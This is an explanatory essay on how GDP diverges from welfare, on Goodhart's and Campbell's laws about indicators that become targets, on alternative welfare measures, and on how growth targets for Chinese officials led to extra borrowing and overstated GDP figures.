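# GDP, welfare and the objectives of powerful AI: what happened when social indicators became targets

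## What it means for an indicator to come apart from welfare

A social indicator is a published number used to stand for something harder to observe. Gross domestic product (GDP) stands for a country's prosperity, a pass rate for what pupils have learned, and a death rate for the health of a population. Governments use such numbers to see how a country is doing, and many also pay, promote or dismiss people according to them. Social scientists have argued for decades about how this affects the numbers. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a modern model means adjusting it until some measured loss falls, so the measure is the target from the start.

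In 1934 Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Welfare means how well people's lives go, including their health, leisure, security and a fair distribution of resources as well as consumption. GDP descends from Kuznets's measure, and more than ninety years later governments still follow it more closely than any other figure, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*.

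### What GDP counts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) traces Kuznets's work to a request from Senator Robert La Follette, who believed that federal spending could lift the country out of the Great Depression and wanted to know where the money should go. The resulting report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), reached the Senate in January of that year.

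The method is simple to state. Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, a bulletin on the same study, added up the market value of the commodities and services that the country produced in a year, then subtracted the materials and equipment that producers used up along the way. GDP differs mainly in leaving the wear on equipment in. Statisticians can also reach it from the spending side:

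GDP = household consumption + private investment + government spending + exports − imports + additions to stocks

Measures such as GDP leave out most of what nobody sells. Kuznets excluded unpaid work within families, because he considered it part of family life rather than business life, and illegal trades such as bootlegging. He also excluded the rent that homeowners in effect pay to themselves, which he put at about $2.7 billion for 1930, not counting farm homes. Statisticians now include an estimate of that rent, so the boundary is partly a matter of convention. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, two former heads of government, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), object that cleaning up an oil spill raises GDP but a parent looking after a child does not.

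Kuznets's own results depended heavily on definitions. Between 1929 and 1932 the income that Americans received fell by 40 per cent, while the income that the economy produced fell by 53 per cent, because businesses had gone from saving to making heavy losses. After a rough adjustment for falling prices, Kuznets put the two declines at perhaps 25 per cent and 30 to 40 per cent respectively. All these figures are defensible measures of the same slump, but none measures how much worse people's lives became. In passages of the Senate report that Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces, Kuznets called it an abuse to treat a 30 per cent fall in income as an equal fall in welfare, or to say that a country with double the income is twice "as well off".

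According to an obituary, *Simon Kuznets*, Kuznets still regarded national income estimates as indicators of changes in economic welfare, and so he took care over what went into them. He had even wanted to count the satisfaction people take in their own work, but gave up because nobody could measure it, as Columbia University Press' *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* recounts. In 1937 he proposed taking armaments out of the total. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes Diane Coyle, who has written a history of GDP, on why he lost. The president would soon need to know everything the country could produce, and a statistic that shrank whenever the government bought weapons would not show that. During the war Kuznets himself used national income accounts to set production targets for the military and civilian economy, as Fogel relates in *Simon S. Kuznets*.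 For that purpose, measuring output rather than welfare was probably the right choice.

### Two kinds of gap

By the end of the 1960s, critics were attacking gross national product, a close relative of GDP, "both as a goal of national effort and as a measuring rod", in the words of Milton Moss's *Introduction* to a conference volume on the national accounts. These two complaints should be kept separate, though people still conflate them.

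One gap between GDP and welfare exists by construction, because GDP has never counted leisure. If a whole country starts working on Sundays, GDP rises and the lost leisure is not recorded. This would have been just as true in 1934, when the estimates were new. Such a gap may be wide or narrow (economists have tried to measure it), and it may also be quite stable. If it is stable, GDP can still show whether welfare is rising or falling, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy still shows whether its owner is losing weight.

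The other gap between an indicator and welfare arises when someone gains by moving the number. An indicator becomes a target when a person or body able to influence it is rewarded or punished for its value. The stakes are the size of that reward or punishment. GDP rises when crews clean up an oil spill, which is a flaw in GDP as a measure of welfare, but nobody spills oil to raise GDP. If a governor's promotion depended on growth, and the governor licensed a leaky oil terminal to get it, output would rise and welfare would fall because output was the target.

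Goodhart's law concerns only this second gap. The first still matters to it, because the obvious way for someone under pressure to raise a number is to take time, money or clean water from whatever the number leaves out.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation through a monetary aggregate, meaning some total of cash and bank deposits. Each country picked the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. That year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his encyclopaedia entry on the subject, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this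 a throwaway line based on limited observation.

An oil shock, a property boom and volatile interest rates had hit every monetary aggregate in those years, so some decline was to be expected. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. A reference work quoted by McIntyre (2000) attributes this to financial institutions, which can easily invent new types of asset that let money bypass whichever total the central bank is holding down. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in place when statisticians collected the data.

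Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion through his work on how to evaluate public programmes. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart spoke in Sydney, and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In the reprint, Campbell (2011), he offers two "pessimistic laws". The more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the temptation to tamper with it, and the more likely the indicator is to damage the activity it was meant to track. He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

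The best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came last. It comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the inspection and rating of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, trace the sentence to a passage on examination performance.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is that the correlation between the indicator and the goal weakens, which doesn't by itself imply that anyone is worse off. Campbell adds that harm follows, so that a police force judged by its figures ends up with bad figures and worse policing. He also treats this as a matter of degree, so light use of an indicator should do less damage than heavy use. Strathern's sentence mentions neither statistics nor degrees. Read literally, it means that every target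 ruins its measure, so a single measure that stayed good after becoming a target would refute it. Campbell thought some official numbers had held up. He named the US census and the cost-of-living index as "relatively immune to distortion" and urged colleagues to study why. His version is the most useful of the three for looking at cases because it allows the effect to vary between them.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) extends the law to any metric that people push so hard that improving it further does no good or does harm. This broader sense includes failures in which nobody games the metric. For instance, a ministry that picks out the school with the highest pass rate is selecting partly for luck, and should expect a lower pass rate from that school next year even if every teacher is honest.

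### One pass rate, several stories

In a hypothetical school, 60 of the 100 final-year pupils pass the state maths exam. The ministry announces a bonus for each percentage point the pass rate rises. A year later, the school reports a pass rate of 75 per cent.

The teachers may have taught better, as the ministry hoped. Or they may have cancelled history and music and spent the hours on maths. That would be diversion, which moves real effort from unmeasured goals to measured ones. The 75 per cent figure is then accurate, but whether the pupils are better off depends on how much the lost history and music were worth. If these children badly needed maths, diversion may have helped them.

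A deputy head may instead have corrected the answers on 15 pupils' sheets. This is falsification, which means changing the reported number without changing what it describes. Or the school may have persuaded 20 pupils who were sure to fail to stay at home on the day of the exam. Sixty passes out of 80 entries is also 75 per cent, and no one has altered a mark. This is selection, which means raising an average by changing who or what is counted. Distortion is the general word for all of these except the better teaching.

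Campbell's anecdotes include real examples of diversion, falsification and selection among clients. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when planners judged them by weight and the smallest when planners judged them by number of items. This diversion left the country short of the nails it needed. American police departments under pressure over the share of crimes they solved falsified their records by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which was easy because nobody else kept a list of complaints. When an employment office rated its staff by placements, they selected among clients, concentrating on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglecting those who most needed help.

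A number that is hard to fake can still do serious harm. In Vietnam, the US military replaced inflated estimates of enemy dead with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, because a count was more cautious and easier to check. Commanders then began to rate battalions by the count, and getting bodies to count became a goal in its own right. Campbell even blamed this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai. The pressure may explain less of the massacre than Campbell claimed, but making a number harder to falsify does not by itself stop people from pursuing it at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

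### How to detect distortion

Distinguishing these explanations takes evidence beyond the headline figure, usually from an audit measure, which is a second measure of the same thing with no rewards or penalties attached. Suppose an inspector gives all 100 pupils a different maths test of equal difficulty, with no bonus at stake. If the teaching improved, about 75 should pass. If the school altered papers or kept pupils at home, about 60 will. If it moved hours from history to maths, the audit will match the exam because the pupils really are better at maths, and the loss will show only in a history test. If it drilled pupils in the question types most common in the exam, the number passing would be somewhere between 60 and 75.

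When English emergency departments had a target for waiting times, official statistics showed 90 per cent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been seen that fast. Thomas and Uminsky, who take these figures from Bevan and Hood, also mention hospitals that made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. Dishonesty explains only part of the 21-point difference, since people in pain are poor timekeepers and may start counting at a different moment from the hospital.

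That difficulty is a reason to look at the same indicator before and after the stakes arrived. A jump alone proves little, because raising the number was the purpose of the bonus. What counts is whether the distance between target and audit measure changed. Say that before the bonus 60 per cent passed the exam and 58 per cent the inspector's test, and that afterwards the figures are 75 and 61. Then

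(75 − 61) − (60 − 58) = 12

and 12 of the 15 points gained are missing from the audit. The original two-point difference was there by construction and drops out. So does any steady quirk of the audit measure, such as pupils trying less hard on a test that does not matter to them, provided that it is the same in both years.

If no earlier figures exist, researchers can instead compare indicators with different stakes. Goodhart did this with the targeted aggregates and the rest. Campbell made a looser comparison in Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. But Campbell was comparing reputations, which is weaker evidence than two measurements of the same thing.

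It also matters who controls the second measure. Goodhart noticed that authorities that have set a target often want to see it met, and may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. In Texarkana, schools paid private contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to particular items on the final test.

For any indicator that became a target, we can ask who was rewarded, what changed, and what an independent measure showed. No one was rewarded on the basis of the national income estimates of 1934, since the figures were new and no official's pay or promotion depended on them. Any gap between those estimates and welfare came from how they were constructed.

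## How closely GDP tracks welfare when it is only being measured

Economists have tried to measure how much GDP diverges from welfare even when nobody gains by changing it. Their results range from a near-perfect match to the finding that world welfare stopped rising in 1978. They disagree mostly because they count different things and assign different prices to what they count.

Their data were collected while governments were under some pressure to keep GDP up. Joseph Stiglitz, who advised President Clinton on economics, points out in Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters* that governments can fail when GDP falls. But this pressure is mild compared with the growth targets that China set for its local officials, and the data are about as close as the evidence gets to a case where GDP is only being measured.

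### A lottery over countries

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) starts from a thought experiment. A person will live a whole life in some country, drawn at random from the lives people actually lead there, without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, how much he will work, or how long he will live. French welfare relative to American welfare, λ (lambda), is the fraction of American consumption that would make him indifferent between life as a random American and life as a random person in France. If λ is 0.9, he values a French life as much as an American life with consumption cut by a tenth at every age.

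To calculate λ, they have to say what a year of life is worth to this person:

value of a year = 5 + log(consumption) − 7.1 × (share of waking time spent working)²

Consumption is measured as a fraction of the American average in 2007. The logarithm means a 10 per cent rise matters equally to a poor person and a millionaire, so an extra thousand dollars matters far more to the poor person. The 5 is the value of simply being alive. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American would be worth $6 million, in line with other economists' estimates.

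Inequality needs no extra assumption. A coin toss between consuming 50 and consuming 150 has the same average as 100 for certain, but a lower average logarithm, so a person drawing lots will prefer the more equal of two countries with the same average consumption. If consumption follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in logarithms), the loss is half of σ², where σ is the standard deviation of log consumption. Lifetime welfare is then life expectancy times the average value of a year, and the comparison with France splits into four terms:

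log λ = (extra French life expectancy ÷ US life expectancy) × value of a French year
+ log(French consumption ÷ US consumption)
+ value of extra French leisure
+ ½ × (US σ² − French σ²)

The figures for 2007 are as follows.

| | France | United States | Effect on log λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per head (US = 100) | 65 | 100 | −0.437 |
| Life expectancy in years | 80.8 | 77.8 | +0.176 |
| Annual hours worked per person | 613 | 836 | +0.067 |
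| Spread of log consumption (σ) | 0.47 | 0.66 | +0.106 |
| Total | | | −0.088 |

A total of −0.088 makes λ about 92 per cent. French GDP per head that year was only 70 per cent of the American figure, and consumption was lower still because the French consume a smaller share of what they produce. Longer French lives do the most to close the gap. Three more years make a life about 4 per cent longer, and since a year is worth roughly 4.5 on this scale, they are equivalent to 18 per cent more consumption.

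Jones and Klenow use this simple version for 152 countries. For 13 countries they also have household surveys, which let them drop the bell-curve assumption and count inequality in leisure. In that version, France in 2005 was at 67 per cent of the American level on GDP and 92 per cent on welfare.

### A correlation of 0.98 and a typical error of 35 per cent

Across the 13 countries, the correlation between λ and GDP per head is 0.98, with both in logarithms, yet in the median country the two differ by about 35 per cent. The correlation is high despite these differences because incomes vary so much between countries. Malawi's GDP per head was 1.3 per cent of the American level, so an error of a third is small by comparison. With errors of that size, GDP per head can still rank countries with very different incomes by welfare, but it can't reliably show small changes in welfare within one country.

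The errors also follow a pattern. Relative to the United States, welfare in the four western European countries is about 22 per cent higher than GDP per head would imply, while in most of the other countries it is 25 to 50 per cent lower, mainly because people die younger. A correlation coefficient misses this sort of error because it measures how close the points lie to a line, not how steep the line is. Ranking countries at similar incomes by GDP can even put them in the wrong order. Russia's GDP per head was 37 per cent of the American level and Mexico's was 29 per cent, but welfare was slightly higher in Mexico because Mexicans could expect to live seven years longer.

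Singapore is the starkest example among rich countries. In 2007 its GDP per head was 117 per cent of the American figure, but its welfare was only 57 per cent. Singapore consumed less than half of its output, and its people worked 1,251 hours a year per person, compared with 836 in the United States. Some of the missing consumption was postponed rather than lost, because investment makes later consumption possible. Still, long hours and heavy investment reliably raise GDP, and Jones and Klenow stress that GDP does not account for the leisure and consumption people give up.

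The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence that GDP tracks welfare than it appears, because consumption makes up most of GDP in most countries and is also the main reason the welfare measure, λ, varies. Jones and Klenow also leave out non-fatal illness, pollution, crime and political freedom, and a measure that included them might correlate less closely with GDP.

The results also depend heavily on the value assigned to being alive. If an American life is worth $5 million instead of $6 million, the median deviation falls to 30 per cent, and at $7 million it rises to 40. For very poor countries, the direction of the comparison matters even more. By the main method, American welfare is 106 times Malawi's. If we ask instead how far Malawian consumption would have to rise to match an American life, the ratio is 796. The first method counts the years that Malawians lose at the low value of a Malawian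 year and the second at the high value of an American one, and more data won't settle which is right.

### Growth is harder to judge than levels

Governments mostly watch changes in GDP, which track welfare less closely than levels do. In the seven countries with surveys from both the 1980s and the 2000s, welfare grew by 3.1 per cent a year and GDP per head by 2.1 per cent. Rising life expectancy accounted for the difference, which was nearly half as large as GDP growth itself. For the 128 countries where Jones and Klenow could estimate growth by the simple method, the spread of their figures implies a correlation between welfare growth and GDP growth of about 0.8, which is useful but much noisier than the 0.98 for levels. China's GDP per head grew by 5.9 per cent a year between 1980 and 2007, but its welfare grew by 4.8 per cent because the share of output that the Chinese consumed fell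 from 78 to 54 per cent.

*A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026) finds that the comparison has moved further in Europe's favour since then. Between 2010 and 2023 GDP per head rose by 25 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the European Union. But on a measure that adjusts income for life expectancy and inequality, the EU had overtaken the United States by 2022. The result depends on how much weight one gives to inequality. The measure is experimental and comes from the European Commission's own research centre, which also found the United States well ahead in resources for the future, such as capital and education.

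William Nordhaus and James Tobin had attempted a similar correction half a century earlier, in reply to critics who doubted that growth did people any good. In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), they adjusted the American national accounts for 1929 to 1965. They removed spending that people regret having to make, such as defence, police and commuting, and added the value of leisure and unpaid work. They also subtracted about 5 per cent for the unpleasantness of city life, estimated from the higher wages people earn in dense places. Their measure of economic welfare grew by 1.1 per cent a year per head, against 1.7 per cent for net national product (output minus wear on equipment). They concluded that growth was real but slower than the official figures suggested.

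That conclusion depends heavily on leisure, which made up about half of their total in 1965. It is hard to say whether radios, cars and washing machines made an hour off worth more in 1965 than in 1929. Welfare per head rose by only 19 per cent over the 36 years if neither leisure nor housework became more productive, and by 126 per cent if both improved as fast as paid work, compared with 88 per cent for net national product. Nordhaus and Tobin preferred a middle case in which housework became more productive but leisure did not. The national accounts cannot be used to check that assumption, because leisure is not sold.

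### The Genuine Progress Indicator

Much bleaker results come from the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) and the closely related Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare. Both start from household consumption, reduce it for inequality, add the value of housework and volunteering, and subtract costs such as crime, pollution and the depletion of resources. *Beyond GDP* (Kubiszewski, Costanza and colleagues, 2013) combined estimates for 17 countries with just over half of the world's people. It found that GPI per head peaked in 1978 and then declined slightly, although world GDP had more than tripled since 1950. GPI and GDP per head rose together almost perfectly until GDP reached about $7,000 per head, and above that GPI fell as GDP grew.

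The world figure is partly an extrapolation. When Chinese data entered the series in 1970, average GPI per head in the sample dropped from $10,794 to $4,364 in one year. To remove such jumps, Kubiszewski, Costanza and colleagues scaled the GPI by the ratio of true world GDP to GDP in their sample. This assumes that the GPI had the same relation to GDP in the missing countries as in the 17 countries sampled, although they were trying to measure that relation.

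A more damaging objection concerns the environmental deductions. Neumayer (2000), in *On the methodology of ISEW, GPI and related measures*, traced them to two assumptions that many of the national studies had copied from an early American one. The first is that each barrel of oil, or its equivalent, would cost $75 to replace with renewable energy in 1988, and that this cost rises by 3 per cent a year:

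deduction in year t = fuel used × $75 × 1.03^(t − 1988)

A country that uses the same amount of fuel every year then sees its deduction double every 24 years. If its economy grows by less than 3 per cent a year, the deduction grows faster than GDP, and the index and GDP must diverge. In the American index for 1990, depletion made up about 37 per cent of all deductions. Neumayer thought it more likely that renewable energy would get cheaper, and solar power has since become much cheaper.

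The second assumption is that climate and other long-term damage accumulates. The early American study charged 50 cents for each barrel in the year it was burned, and again in every later year. If use stays at a billion barrels a year, the charge grows from $0.5 billion in the first year to $15 billion in the thirtieth. Kubiszewski, Costanza and colleagues defend cumulative charges because a drained wetland is missing every year, not just in the year it was drained. That is reasonable if the charge covers one year's loss. But the British version charged each tonne of greenhouse gas for all the damage it would ever do, and then charged it again the following year. When Neumayer removed the rising cost and the accumulation, the environmental items no longer produced a turning point.

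In Australia, much of the slowdown in the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) after the mid-1970s came from unpaid work moving into the market. GDP counts this work as new output, while the GPI mostly treats it as paid work replacing unpaid work. Newer estimates for Europe in the Center for Sustainable Economy's *New Research Finds EU’s Welfare Increasingly Divergent with GDP Growth* (2024) still show the gap between GDP and welfare widening. Yet in *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW)*, Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for a threshold beyond which growth reduces welfare as inconclusive. They also simulated the index for Spain and found, to their surprise, that a cut in working hours lowered it relative to business as usual. Their version counts unpaid work but not leisure, which made up half of welfare in Nordhaus and Tobin's measure.

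These methods can give very different results for China. According to Kubiszewski (2015), Chinese GPI stopped keeping up with GDP in the mid-1990s and levelled off or fell, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.8 per cent annual growth in welfare that Jones and Klenow found for 1980 to 2007. Their measure counts longer lives, which the GPI omits, but their figure for China does not subtract the harm from pollution. The 1978 peak is therefore weak evidence that people's lives stopped improving, though it is a fair warning that GDP would not show it if they had.

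### Happiness and life expectancy

Asking people how satisfied they are avoids having to set prices. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier as the country grew richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people compare their income with their neighbours', so they feel no better off when everyone's income rises. Another is that they get used to what they have.

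Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008, using surveys from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, at much the same rate between countries as between people within a country, and they found no income above which it stops rising. They pointed out that the survey in Japan, the standard example of growth without rising happiness, had changed its questions over the years, and that satisfaction tended to rise while the wording stayed the same. They accepted that the United States did not fit the pattern.

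If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, we should expect slow progress. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. At 2 per cent growth, income takes 35 years to double, so satisfaction rises by little more than a hundredth of a point a year, which a recession or a reworded question can easily hide. Easterlin replied that the gains others had found reflected recoveries from slumps, and that the link with growth disappears over a decade or more. The dispute depends on how long the series are and on whether people mean the same thing by a seven in different decades. Gallup, whose surveys are the main international source, asks people to place their lives between the worst and the best possible for them, and the best possible life may improve as a country gets richer.

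Recent figures support Easterlin's view, at least for the United States. Average life satisfaction there fell from 7.27 in 2010 to 6.72 in 2023, while in the slower-growing European Union it rose from 6.43 to 6.58. These figures cover only two regions over 13 years that included a pandemic, so they are too limited to establish a general law.

American life expectancy fell in the years before the pandemic while GDP kept rising, as Stiglitz notes in Scientific American. Addictive painkillers set off an epidemic of drug deaths, and both the manufacturers' profits and the cost of treating the victims added to GDP. By Jones and Klenow's formula, longer lives contributed 0.9 of the 3.1 percentage points by which American welfare grew each year between 1984 and 2006, and that contribution vanishes when life expectancy stops rising. A fall of four months would lower welfare as much as a 2 per cent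 cut in consumption, or about one year's growth. This estimate values a life at $6 million, but a much lower value would still give a loss where GDP shows a gain. Stiglitz wants governments to watch a dashboard of several indicators, and *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, belongs to the same movement.

### Pritchett's defence of growth

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, thinks that people in rich countries have drawn the wrong lesson from complaints like these. For most of the world, he argues, the pressing concerns are food, clean water, schooling and child survival, and GDP per head tracks these extremely well. Pritchett and Lewis (2026), in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, argue that the choice of index hardly matters. If a measure covers basics rather than luxuries, draws on several areas of life and weights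 them defensibly, nearly all of its variation between countries will track GDP per head.

The title makes two claims. Growth is "enough" in that countries with high GDP per head have high levels of the basics, such as clean water. "Only" growth is enough because no country reaches those levels while staying poor. Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022) reports that every country in the bottom fifth by GDP per head has very low levels of basic wellbeing. If social policy could substitute for income, some of those countries should have achieved higher levels. Pritchett (2024) finds the same strong association for poverty rates and for broad measures of social progress, and adds that when a country's median household consumption grows, the poor nearly always share in the growth. He calls this "a fact, but not a theorem", meaning that growth could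 in principle fail to improve wellbeing but rarely has.

This is compatible with most of the criticism. The relationship is steep among poor countries and flattens out among rich ones, where almost everyone already has the basics. In *Economic Growth in Five Figures (one with five variants)*, Pritchett accepts that rich countries may decide not to put their own growth first, but he objects when they project that preference onto countries where another doubling of income would still reduce child deaths. Jones and Klenow's results strengthen his case, since they show most poor countries even further behind rich ones in welfare than in GDP.

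Corvalan replies that GDP alone cannot show how people experience poverty or which obstacle matters most at a given time. That is true, and it limits how a ministry can use the figure, but it is not evidence against the correlation between GDP and welfare. Botswana is a better counterexample. Its GDP per head grew by 6.3 per cent a year between 1980 and 2007, among the fastest rates in the world, while AIDS cut life expectancy from 60.5 to 52.1 years. A country can therefore depart from the global pattern for a quarter of a century, although one epidemic does not overturn that pattern.

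It is less clear how much of the correlation is causal. Rich countries also tend to have capable governments, which may be partly responsible for the clinics and schools. The countries in Pritchett's data became rich over generations, mostly by getting better at producing things that people wanted. An official can also raise this year's GDP by getting people to work longer hours or by building a bridge that nobody needs. The national accounts count this increase in the same way, but the official has no particular reason to build a clinic.

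## Growth targets for Chinese local officials

Chinese mayors and provincial governors have often had a personal reason to build such bridges. Their superiors in the Communist Party appoint them and, since the market reforms that began in 1978, have come to promote or demote them largely based on how fast local GDP grows. Superiors also judge them on other targets, such as ceilings on accident deaths, but growth has counted most. At least sixty other countries set growth targets, though few are known to tie officials' careers to them.

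### How a national target reaches a city

Each March the central government announces a national growth target at the National People's Congress, the legislature. The levels below it are the provinces, then more than 330 cities, then counties and townships. Each negotiates its target with the level above before announcing it. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, found that from 2004 to 2022 the average provincial target was consistently higher than the national one, and the average city target was higher still. Before 2010 each of these gaps was about two percentage points.

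Suppose Beijing sets a growth target of 6 per cent. A province that aims for 7 can fall a little short and still satisfy Beijing, and its announcement tells its cities that it expects at least 7 from them. The cities have the same two reasons to announce 8. Provinces rarely set targets below the national figure, because doing so looks like weakness. The north-eastern province of Jilin did so in 2018, when it chose 6 per cent against a national target of 6.5 and gave its painful move away from heavy industry as the reason.

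It is less obvious why the targets don't climb without limit. David Yang, an economist who commented on Chang and colleagues' work, infers that missing a self-imposed target must hurt an official. But the harm can't be ruinous, because cities met their targets only about half the time. Yang considers the motives for setting high targets largely unknown.

Cities also raise their growth targets more readily than they lower them. The further a city had beaten its last target, the more likely it was to raise the next one, while the size of a miss had much less effect on the next target. When Chinese growth slowed after 2010, local targets therefore fell too slowly, and officials came under more pressure even though their rewards had not increased.

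### Before and after the target began to bind

Between 2002 and 2008, national growth exceeded its target every year by 1 to 3.4 percentage points. From 2012 to 2019, it stayed within half a point of the target. The first published figures for 2014 and 2015 were 0.1 points below target, and statisticians later revised both up to exactly the target.

This allows a comparison of one indicator before and after its target became hard to meet. Chang and colleagues checked provincial GDP growth against retail sales and the revenue of publicly listed firms. Promotion depended far less on these measures, so they provide a rough check on the GDP figures. The researchers compared provinces within the same year and adjusted for differences in income, inflation and the mix of industries.

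| Change that went with one extra percentage point of provincial GDP growth | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in listed firms' revenue (points) | +1.77 | −0.07 |
| Growth in retail sales (points) | +0.90 | +0.06 |

In the first period, provinces with faster GDP growth also had faster-growing firms and more retail activity. In the second, neither relationship was statistically distinguishable from zero. The link between city GDP growth and productivity faded in the same way.

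The contrast is less certain than the table suggests. The drop for firm revenue is about twice its published standard error (the typical size of a chance error), which is just enough to take seriously. The drop for retail sales is 1.6 times its standard error and the drop for productivity is about equal to its own, so neither is convincing alone. A listed firm may also sell most of its goods outside the province where it is based. Still, all three measures moved in the same direction, and Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, noted that the productivity result agrees with earlier national studies.

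Other things also changed between the two periods. The central government had strictly forbidden local governments to borrow without permission, but after the financial crisis of 2008 it launched a huge stimulus and let them borrow through companies set up for the purpose. The target tightened and credit became easier at almost the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What officials did when growth fell short

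To see how officials responded, Chang and colleagues calculated a gap for each place and year:

gap = growth achieved − growth target

They then compared places with the same growth but different targets. If two provinces both grew by 8 per cent, but one had aimed for 8 and the other for 9, the second increased its infrastructure investment by an extra 0.4 per cent of GDP on average. Provinces that hit their target exactly had invested about 1.25 per cent of GDP more than those that narrowly missed or beat it, which suggests that some of them invested more in order to reach the target.

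Building can raise GDP within the same year, because local governments keep a stock of projects ready to start and Chinese accounting rules let them count part of a project's value while it is still under construction. Paying for it is harder, because they settle their regular budgets with the central government at the start of the year. They can sell land, since the state owns it and cities are the only sellers, but extra land sales raised only 0.07 per cent of GDP for each percentage point of shortfall. Most of the money came from debt, which rose by 0.76 per cent of GDP per point. Companies set up by local governments did much of this borrowing, and it did not appear on the governments' own books.

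Between 2011 and 2019 the average city target exceeded national growth every year, and the shortfalls added up to 18.4 percentage points. Multiplying gives the extra debt that Chang and colleagues attribute to over-ambitious targets:

18.4 × 0.76 = 14.0 per cent of GDP

They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out borrowing by cities that met their targets. But the 0.76 comes from data for 2015 to 2022, and its statistical uncertainty allows anything from about 1 to 27 per cent of GDP. Officials also chose their own targets. Ambition may lead a mayor both to set a high target and to borrow heavily, in which case a lower target alone would not have stopped the borrowing.

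Much of this money paid for real things, so the main distortion here is the diversion of resources from other uses. China now has more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway, and the metro systems of its largest cities carry millions of people a day. Construction raised GDP, and honest statistics would include that growth. The harm depends on what people gave up for the construction and whether anyone needed it.

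Many places did need infrastructure early on. Research that Chang and colleagues cite finds that it raised productivity strongly in the first half of the 2000s, but on balance hardly at all after 2005. Rogoff says that more than 70 per cent of the spending after the crisis went to smaller, poorer cities, many of which are losing people. Local borrowing also took up credit that private firms could have used. GDP counts an investment when it is made and again when it produces something, so a country can report fast growth for years before anyone discovers that a district will stay empty.

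Wendy Edelberg, another economist at the discussion of the paper, suggested that a Chinese official might reply that infrastructure pays off slowly, so it may be too early to judge from the disappointing years. That is plausible for a railway but harder to believe for housing in a shrinking city.

### False figures

Local officials can also report growth that never took place. Local statistical offices formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide their staff's promotions. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares the sum of the provinces' GDP with the national figure. In the mid-1990s the sum was 4 to 6 per cent below the national figure. From the mid-2000s it was about 5 per cent above. Between those periods, the party had written local economic performance into its rules for evaluating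 officials.

The excess was in industrial output and investment, while the provinces' consumption figures added up correctly. The national bureau knew about the problem and lowered the provincial numbers. Hsieh and colleagues checked whether it lowered them enough by using receipts from value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and purchases. A local government had to pass most of this tax to the central government, so inflating the receipts would have cost it money.

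Between 2009 and 2016, reported industrial GDP grew by about 8.7 per cent a year, but the tax collected on it grew by only 5.3 per cent. Industry makes up about a third of the economy, so if the tax figures are right, this 3.4-point gap added about 1.1 points a year to reported GDP growth. Similar corrections for shops, wholesalers and construction raise the estimated overstatement to about 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016.

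David Dollar, who had been the US Treasury's envoy in Beijing, objected that the government changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the time of the crisis, so tax receipts could have lagged behind output without anyone lying. He preferred a second method in the same paper, which predicts industrial output from electricity use, rail freight and trade. It puts the overstatement at only 0.6 points. Almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from 2010 and 2011. For 2012 to 2016 the methods give 1.3 and 1.0 points, and Dollar concluded that the evidence for an overstatement of about one point a year is solid. Much of the overstatement came from ten provinces in the north-east and the interior, while the big coastal provinces had fairly reliable figures.

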